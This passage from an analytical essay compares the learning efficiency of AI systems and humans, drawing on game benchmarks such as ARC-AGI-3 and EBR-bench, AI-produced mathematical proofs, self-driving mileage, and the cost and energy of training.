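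Together, these methods might reduce the need for data by one or two orders of magnitude, though nobody has shown that their benefits combine. The remaining gap would be large, and the methods require more computing for each word. Companies may accept this, since they can buy more chips more easily than they can find another internet's worth of text.

### Better text or better learners?

Language models have improved enormously since 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that most of the improvement in their initial training came from better data rather than from models becoming better at learning. The researchers took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained new models with every combination of design and collection, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Then they worked out how much less compute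 a newer design or a newer collection needed to reach the same score.

Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a much larger part of the web, and its creators had trained a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44. But the researchers directly measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the two gains seem to overlap.

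All of these models were tiny. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of what DeepSeek's main stage took. The researchers warn that small models have little room for useless text and so benefit more from careful selection of training text. They also think the most important new designs were those that made very large models possible, by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, and a small experiment can't detect that. The study also measured savings in compute, which isn't the same as learning more from each word.

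Even so, a factor of 3.7 from six years of better designs is very small compared with the gap between models and children. It supports Patel's view that developers have mostly improved the text they train models on, rather than how much the models learn from it. Children learn to talk from whatever their families happen to say, without a program that selects the most instructive sentences. Developers also can't keep selecting from the same web pages forever. The researchers didn't test whether text written by models can replace new human text, which they consider a crucial question for further progress in initial training.

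## Experiments on learning unfamiliar games

Children and language models end up knowing different things, so comparing how many words each learns from is hard to interpret. Unfamiliar video games allow a cleaner comparison, because a person and a program can play the same game with the same controls, and researchers can count how many moves each needs to win.

Machines used to need far more practice than people to learn a game. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year. But people come to the game knowing what a soldier, a wall and a map are, whereas AlphaStar started from random parameters. Researchers can test how much this prior knowledge matters by disguising familiar things in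 the games people play, or by building knowledge of them into a program.

### What people already know about games

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) used a simple platform game, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and monsters. They made versions of it that each removed one kind of clue:

- Meaning. Plain blocks of colour replaced the ladders, monsters and other recognisable things.
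- Prominence. Extra blocks with no function hid the ones that mattered.
- Use. A textured background made it hard to see where the player could stand or climb.
- Similarity. Things that worked the same way no longer looked alike.
- Gravity. The whole game lay on its side.

Each single change slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked all the main visual clues to objects at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked.

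A learning program that started with none of this knowledge played a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects made little difference to it, because it had no prior knowledge of them. It was slower when objects with the same function looked different.

Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full effect is probably larger, because even players of the masked version knew how to steer a character and expected objects to stay where they were. The experiment can't separate inherited knowledge from what people learn as children, but some of the knowledge, such as what a ladder is for, must be learned.

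Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse and built human-like assumptions into a program. The program represented a game as a set of objects that move and collide, some of which pursue goals. From a few minutes of play, it worked out the rules of the particular game and encoded them in a small simulator, which it used to plan its moves and choose what to try next. It learned 90 games in the style of old Atari titles nearly as fast as people did.

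The program's speed suggests that a learner with the right assumptions can match people without an exotic learning rule. It is not evidence that neural networks can learn as efficiently, because the program was not a neural network. The researchers also wrote its assumptions by hand for a narrow family of games, and doing the same for driving or medicine would be far harder.

### Practising inside a model

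A learner that knows little at the start can still save on real experience by practising in simulation. EfficientZero V2, a program that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns in roughly this way:

1. It plays the game for a while and records each screen, its move and any points it scored.
2. It trains a network to take a compressed description of the screen and a possible move, and predict what will happen next and how many points will follow. This network is its *world model*.
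3. Before each real move, it picks a few candidates and follows them several steps ahead inside the world model. It drops the less promising half, looks more closely at the rest, and repeats this until one move is left.
4. It adjusts its parameters so that it will favour the chosen move in similar situations.
5. It goes back to old recordings and searches again with its improved model, so it can draw new lessons from a move it made an hour ago.

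In a standard test called Atari 100k, the program starts each of 26 games from scratch and may make only 100,000 moves, about two hours of play. Researchers usually report the result relative to a human tester:

(program's score − random player's score) / (tester's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human tester. EfficientZero V2's median score was 1.29, and it beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raised its mean to 2.43, but it scored far below the tester on some other games. Programs like this do worst when points are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find any. Knowing what a key or a door is for helps most in those games.

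A network with no inherited knowledge beat a person on most of these games after two hours, which makes it hard to argue that networks trained with backpropagation always need vastly more experience than people.

The Dreamer programs of Danijar Hafner and colleagues rely even more on simulated play. In 2023 DreamerV3 became the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Collecting a diamond takes thousands of moves, with very little reward along the way. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised only inside that simulator, and could then collect diamonds in the real game.

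All this practice takes computing power. A program that simulates 16 moves before each real one would make 1.6 million simulated moves over 100,000 real ones, and more when it revisits old recordings. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot that might break something with every mistake. It is less useful in chess, where a real game takes a computer about as much computation as a simulated one.

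Steven Byrnes argues that simulated games should count when we compare machines with people. By his figure, AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a game mentally pays little attention to anything else, so mental practice takes time away from new experience. At one imagined game a minute, 16 hours a day, 40 million games would take a person 114 years.

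The brain could conceivably run such simulations unconsciously and much faster, but Byrnes finds this implausible. If he is right, the two-hour figure for Atari play overstates how well EfficientZero V2 learns compared with a person. That may not matter to a company with plenty of chips and little data, because the method reduces the need for real experience either way.

### Games without instructions

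The programs above specialise in games. A harder test is whether a general-purpose model can work out a game that nobody has prepared it for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The test consists of 135 small games from the foundation's game studio. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine several rules the player has had to discover.

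The designers allowed only knowledge they consider basic to everyone: that objects persist and collide, that some things act with a purpose, simple geometry, and gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore lack the meanings that Dubey and colleagues hid, but keep many of the other clues people rely on. The designers also checked that random play would almost never win a level beyond the introduction. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less on these.

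Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, and a typical attempt took about seven minutes. They got at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the around ten people who tried each game finished every level. The designers dropped games that didn't meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which were the easier ones. All ten players solved one game, but only two of fourteen solved another. Overall, players solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

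### How the scoring works

For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. People who got stuck don't affect it. If the baseline is h actions and a program takes a actions, the program scores

(h/a)²

with a maximum of 1.15. As ARC Prize explains in its documentation, a program that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio punishes programs that try everything until something works. In the official tests, ARC Prize also stops a program that uses five times as many actions as the baseline.

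Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a program that fails only the last level can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games and cannot exceed 100%.

A program with a perfect score has therefore finished every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished that level. Most people would score far lower because they don't finish most of the games.

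### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI then argued that the test setup had lowered its models' scores. In the standard setup, a model keeps only what it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that keeps this reasoning and compresses the record when it gets too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had passed the first level.

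GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one of the adapter runs, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as many moves as people do. It had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to win.

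In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It too needed the adapter. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

The adapter seems closer to the conditions in the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface, and it believes a truly general system should cope with it. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts this if the settings and costs are clear.

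Other kinds of help would be harder to accept. Researchers at Duke University built software around Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In the successful case, the researchers had probably done part of the learning themselves. OpenAI's adapter manages memory in a general way, so this objection applies to it much less.

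### Learning without changing a parameter

Astra's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so it has to keep everything it learns about a game in its context, which is called in-context learning. Each layer of the model combines information from the earlier text, so all of that text affects what the model computes for the next token. A note that a certain button turns an arm can therefore change the model's next move as effectively as a change to its parameters would.

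Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and what steps to take, in order. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

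This is much like what Tsividis and colleagues' program did, except that nobody wrote Astra's assumptions about objects and goals by hand. Astra presumably acquired them in training. Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he felt that the notes vindicated him. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

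ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence either. ARC Prize's games give players advantages that a new employee in an office lacks: the rules are fixed, the game has a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### What the action count leaves out

ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game. A model can reason at length, call tools and reconsider its plan before each move without lowering its score. People also think between moves, but the testers asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because a model that tries out ten plans in its reasoning has practised without adding to its move count.

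The cost of these runs is a rough guide to how much computing they took. Astra's adapter runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000, and its best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of about nine games, or 0.067 cents a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game, about 500,000 times as much.

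That ratio compares an energy bill with OpenAI's price, which also covers chips, buildings and staff, and may include a profit. If electricity made up only 1% of that price, Astra would still have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain. By this measure, Astra is far less efficient here than on the office task discussed earlier, where it and the brain were nearly equal.

The machine's disadvantage is smaller when measured by price. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried. At the 42% success rate on the public games, and with the $5 bonus, that comes to about $35 for each game they solved. Astra cost roughly ten times as much, though the ratio would be somewhat lower if people fail more often on the private games.

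With the adapter, Astra cost less to run at its highest reasoning setting ($17,332) than with reasoning turned off ($23,457), when it still scored 96.7%. This is probably because a model that plans better needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request to the model.

The action count also leaves out what each player learned before the game, which for Astra probably includes a lot of practice at other tasks. ARC Prize has evidence that its earlier puzzles ended up in AI training data. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model used the right numbers for the puzzles' colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

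Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games. Entrants to ARC Prize's 2026 competition were free to design for this one format. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The same team had won a preview competition the year before with 12.58% on a smaller set of games. These results show that a system can learn the format, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle something entirely new. Outsiders can't tell from Astra's score how much of its preparation resembled the test.

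### Getting better with practice

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is fairly short, and a player gets only one attempt. Many jobs take much longer to learn, and people get better at them with repetition. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of this slower kind of learning.

Earthborne Rangers is a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI uses a section of the game that takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives, which the player has to discover. A model plays the section ten times, and its score is the better of the last two attempts. It has the rulebook, can look up cards, and can keep notes. The notes matter a great deal because the software repeatedly compresses the model's context, even within a single game.

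At first, practice made no difference. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that models' scores stayed flat over 30 attempts, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The main reason was a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play. The two best models took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

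The models also explored too little. A player builds a new deck before each attempt, and the best deck can score twice as much as the worst. Although 80% of the attempts were free for experiments, the models mostly kept to a few decks. An outside audit found that they left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying gaming experience, 13 of whom stayed in the study. They played the same version for $30 an hour, with a bonus for high scores. One player reached all 21 objectives.

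In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. Even without the card, the leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best one.

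A model may score well because it was already skilled at the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing its score after ten attempts with its score in a separate run that allows only two. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI researcher Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

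"Almost as much as humans" is an approximate comparison, because Epoch AI measured people differently. People can't forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so Epoch AI compared their first two attempts with their last two. They knew that their early attempts wouldn't count and may have tried less hard to score, which would exaggerate their improvement. The 13 participants also came from the researchers' own networks, so they can't represent the public, and a model that already plays well has less room to improve.

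Another experiment from August looked at players' choice of moves rather than their scores. Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, according to the summary in *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026). With practice, 29 of the students moved away from habits such as always taking the largest immediate gain. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief and unsteady progress. They reflected on their mistakes but seldom turned their conclusions into lasting changes in how they played. The July results from EBR-bench fit this finding well, while later EBR-bench results suggest that newer models are better at using what they write down.

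### Learning from scratch and learning after training

EfficientZero V2 and GPT-6 Astra both learn games quickly, but they differ in how much prior training they have. EfficientZero V2 starts each Atari game with random parameters and learns it in two hours of play, though it can't explain the rules. Astra can learn dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

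People are hard to place between them. They have much less training than Astra by any count of words, yet Dubey and colleagues' players were more than ten times slower without their usual clues. So when an adult learns a game in two minutes, we can't credit that speed to either the brain's learning rule or prior knowledge alone. The adult relies on prior knowledge, but acquired it with less language than any comparable model.

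Astra's result therefore does not affect the main claim of Patel and Sutskever, that models need far more data than people to become capable in the first place. It does weaken Patel's further claim that even a trained model needs much more practice than a person to learn each new skill. That claim no longer holds for short games with clear rules, though it may still hold for skills that have to last after the context is gone.

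A developer who wants superhuman AI may need only the second kind of efficiency, if the training covers enough of what the system will meet. The extra computing could then be well worth its price. Astra is an expensive way to solve a puzzle at $342 a game, but if each move were a week-long laboratory experiment, a system that needed half as many experiments would pay for itself almost immediately. Whether it would need fewer is uncertain, because laboratory research doesn't start with an easy level as the games do.

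## What AI systems in use show

AI systems have most clearly overtaken people in mathematical research, which needs no laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. AI did this without relying mainly on counterexamples, which take more patience than insight to find. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

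### Open problems in mathematics

OpenAI posted the largest batch, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts give full solutions to 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Within days, the company withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

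Leech and colleagues explain that one of the manuscripts concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns using addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved that no algorithm can do this for solutions in fractions either. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

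Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It holds that all the points that matter lie on a single line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians confirmed the next day with several different checking programs.

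Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, accepted that a computer had checked it. When asked whether he understood it, he said "Not yet", according to Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct, one human brain, using about 20 watts, achieved the same result.

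So the best machines are ahead of people at proving and disproving statements that people have already formulated. Choosing what to work on is a different skill. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that models were weak at understanding why a problem was worth solving and "don't have broader agendas". Most of the results above came later, but people picked those problems too.

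### How much work a proof takes

The computing behind these results varies enormously.

| Result (2026) | Parallel work | Text the model wrote | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results from OpenAI, August | Unknown | Unknown | $2,000 for all ten |
| Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, August | About 60 agents for a day and a half | 31 million tokens | $1,600 |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 130 billion tokens | $6.5 million |
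| Average result in OpenAI's October release | Unknown | 1 to 20 million tokens | $100 to $1,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An agent here is a copy of a model that works by itself with tools such as a search engine and a programming environment. The first price comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues converted very roughly into tokens and dollars. The other two prices assume $50 per million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison applied that rate when he calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its September problems would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra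 prices.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The work used 10,000 AI agents. If all of them ran throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. They wrote about 650 tokens for every word a person takes in by the age of 18. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

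Parallel work helps so much in mathematics because a checker can pick out the one attempt that succeeds. Suppose that a single attempt at a problem has a chance of only 1 in 1,000. With n independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A system that reasons badly most of the time can therefore still solve the problem, provided something reliably rejects the failures. If nobody could tell a correct proof from a wrong one, the other 2,999 attempts would only bury the good one.

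The agents built on one another's results, with help from OpenAI's staff. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, and nearly 100 agents first solved a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. Staff had begun the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the famous problems. Knowing that a solution probably exists is an advantage, though it doesn't supply a proof.

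The August result on the zeta function needed less guidance. Anthropic reports that an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. After more encouragement, it proved in a second session that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. The proof combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. Few mathematicians could know all the relevant literature well, but a model trained on trillions of tokens may have seen most of it. Claude's inefficient learning didn't prevent it from making new discoveries, and the breadth of what it had learned probably helped.

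Most of the prices in the table seem to leave out failed attempts. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems for the October release, or about eleven for every result. If each problem took the same amount of computing, the price per result rises to between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap for new mathematics. Some results were also much harder than the average. One October paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could have been, and OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it took far more than three hours of computing.

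### Millions of miles of practice

AI systems also drive cars, where a failure can kill someone rather than just waste computing time, as a failed proof does. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered about 200 million miles on public roads in American cities.

A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 50 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven between about 130,000 and 330,000 times as far. But the teenager also has about 16 years of experience of how things move, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that people still learn from at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. We can check this with the same average speed and 16 waking hours a day:

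- The teenager has had 16 × 365 × 16 ≈ 93,000 waking hours.
- Waymo's 200 million miles took about 7 million hours, roughly 70 times as many.
- Tesla's customers have driven around 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which took about 330 million hours, roughly 3,600 times as many.

The estimate therefore fits Tesla but looks too high for Waymo, unless we also count the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation. The totals are the miles the companies have driven, and a car could have learned the same skill from fewer. Waymo's cars, for example, could already drive themselves when they covered those 200 million miles.

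The teenager is also a poor benchmark for skill, because someone with 50 hours of practice can pass a driving test but is still a beginner. Even a person who drives 10,000 miles a year for 40 years covers only 400,000 miles, and Waymo's cars have 500 times that much practice. The cars also have sensors covering every direction, and they don't get drunk or glance at a phone. If they crash less often than people, some of that advantage probably comes from avoiding the lapses of attention that psychologists measure in people, rather than from understanding traffic better.

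Rare situations test that understanding better than miles of ordinary traffic. Most people know what a row of police cars across a road means, even if they have never seen one, because they know about police officers in general. A driving system may need training on enough similar scenes, which is the weakness one would expect from a learner with poor data efficiency. A low crash rate would not rule it out, because unusual scenes make up a tiny share of ordinary driving. People misread odd scenes too, and without a count of how often they do, we can't tell whether driverless cars are worse. Unlike human drivers, all the cars in a fleet run similar software, so a single flaw can affect the whole fleet, though a correction can also reach every car.

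### The small computer in a car

Part of the gap in driving data may come from the size of the network rather than the way it learns. The network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer and respond at once. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, about a three-thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. Eight chips that might together serve a large language model have about 70 times as much memory.

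In the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models, the part of the error due to size is A/Nᵃ, with a at about 0.35. Dividing the number of parameters, N, by 3,000 multiplies that part by

3,000^0.35 ≈ 16

If a self-driving car's errors come partly from limited data and partly from the small size of its network, more driving can reduce only the part due to limited data. Manufacturers would then be using enormous amounts of data to make up for a small network, and the cars may need bigger computers before they can handle every road.

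Nobody has shown that the language formula applies to driving, and the comparison with a whole brain overstates how much size can explain. A driver can steer while holding a conversation, so driving uses only part of the brain. Size also does not easily explain why, as Steven Byrnes points out, no company has demonstrated a general learner that picks up driving in 30 hours, even on a computer too large for a car. A lack of simulated practice is not the reason either, since Waymo and Tesla already train their software in learned simulators. Size probably accounts for some of the gap, and the learning method for much of the rest.

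### Why a wasteful learner can be cheap

Dwarkesh Patel asks what would happen if a person had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would be old by the end and could then do only one job at a time. A company pays to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for.

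If preparing a model for some kind of task costs F, and each task then costs c to run, the average cost over n tasks is

F/n + c

Suppose that people charge w for the same task. The model becomes the cheaper option once

n > F/(w − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to prepare and $5 in computing per task, while a person charges $50 per task. The model becomes cheaper after about 2.2 million tasks. A system that needed a tenth as much data and computing to prepare might cost $10 million and would become cheaper after about 220,000 tasks. Better data efficiency would therefore matter little for bookkeeping, which people do many millions of times a year. It could determine whether a model is worth preparing for repairing antique organs, though there may never be enough of that work to repay even $10 million.

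Companies also have to keep paying for training because they replace their models often. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing to train models in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing to run them. That year's training would come to $1 a session if spread over 3 billion sessions, or 10 cents if spread over 30 billion. These figures are old, and OpenAI has since grown a great deal, but training was still the larger expense when ChatGPT already had a huge number of users.

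The same reasoning applies to energy. On the 404-minute office task from the first section, a brain used about 135 watt-hours and a model used between 50 and 500. We can now add the energy each used for learning.

A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years. If its owner then works for 80,000 hours, that is enough time for about 12,000 such tasks, and the upbringing adds roughly 265 watt-hours to each. For the model, take the 10²⁵ FLOP of DeepSeek's main training stage and assume that it ran on NVIDIA's Rubin chips at 40% of their top speed, with 2.5 kilowatts for each chip. The energy is then

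10²⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁵ per second) × 2.5 kilowatts ≈ 4.3 million kilowatt-hours

as much as 1,400 brains use while growing up. Multiplying by ten, as a guess at what experiments, failed runs and later training add, gives 43 million kilowatt-hours, or 43 watt-hours per task if the model does a billion tasks.

| Energy per task | Brain | Model, after a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 265 watt-hours | 43 watt-hours |
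| Doing the task | 135 watt-hours | 50 to 500 watt-hours |
| Total | 400 watt-hours | 93 to 543 watt-hours |

Under these assumptions, training the model took about 14,000 times as much energy, but the model could still use less per task. That depends heavily on how many tasks it does. If it did only a million, training would add 43,000 watt-hours to each.

The energy used to produce a mathematical proof is harder to estimate. Suppose again that electricity makes up 1% of the price and costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate ARC Prize uses. An average result in the October release then took 5 to 50 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for 250 to 2,500 hours. A mathematician would have used less energy than the model if they settled such a problem in less than six weeks of full-time work, but more if they needed two years. On the same assumptions, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 325,000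 kilowatt-hours, or 8,000 working years of brain energy. A hundred mathematicians working full-time since 1934, when Jean Leray showed that the equations have solutions in a weaker sense, would have used slightly more. So it isn't clear that the machine was less efficient than the profession as a whole, even on a problem where OpenAI used a great deal of computing power.

### Examples made by experts

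Preparing a model takes human work as well as money and energy. In training by trial and reward, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the model learns to produce more like the successful ones. The model can't learn this way if it never succeeds. Patel argues that developers therefore need examples from human experts in every field to raise the model's chance of success above zero. Companies that supply such examples and the practice tasks built around them earn billions of dollars a year.

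He adds that rivals can get much of the benefit cheaply by training their own models on a leading model's answers, though they can't copy its internal design that way. When he wrote, models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones, and he takes this as a sign that data drives most progress. The short gap is suggestive, but rivals also read the same research and hire from the same pool of engineers, so they could catch up quickly even if better methods mattered more.

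Superhuman AI can be a set of systems, so one could imagine building it field by field. Suppose that the economy contains 5,000 distinct skills and that each takes 300 experts, who work 100 hours at $100 an hour. The total is

5,000 × 300 × 100 × $100 = $15 billion

which large AI companies could afford. The number of skills is invented, and a real list would keep growing as jobs changed. But the sum suggests that the need for expert examples makes broad ability expensive without putting it out of reach.

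But expert examples mainly teach a model to do what experts already do, and superhuman AI has to do clearly better on many tasks. To get there, a developer needs a way to recognise work that is better than an expert's. Lean does this for proofs, and crash records do it for driving, though much more slowly. A school that tries a new way of teaching may wait ten years to see how its pupils turn out, and even then they may have done well for other reasons. Where feedback is this slow or unclear, a learner that can draw the right lesson from a few cases has an advantage that is hard to match with more computing.

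### Where people are still ahead

Developers chose mathematics and driving partly because success is easy to recognise and data is plentiful, so the two are not a random sample of what people do. The results in mathematics refute the claim that a machine must learn as efficiently as a brain before it can surpass people at anything difficult. They are much weaker evidence about how many other fields machines will surpass people in. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

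People are most clearly ahead of AI in physical work. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware is already good enough for a lot of useful work. Companies have recorded millions of hours of such demonstrations, but robots trained on them still can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks. The obstacle is therefore how robots learn, and Patel thinks this is the main reason robotics has not become an enormous industry.

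Office work is harder to judge. Patel distinguishes between jobs whose tasks a model can be trained for in advance and jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. The work of bank tellers and travel agents was so predictable that machines took over much of it long before modern AI. He puts software engineering in the second group, although many people expect it to be among the first jobs lost to AI.

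Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will make their work more valuable. But demand could rise even if models wrote better code than people, because cheaper code makes more projects worth starting, so his guess about jobs doesn't measure skill.

Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes and find out whether anyone wants the result, and faster coding doesn't do those jobs. If companies keep hiring programmers to do them, we still won't know how much of that work current models can't do and how much companies haven't yet given them.

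## What forecasters conclude about superhuman AI

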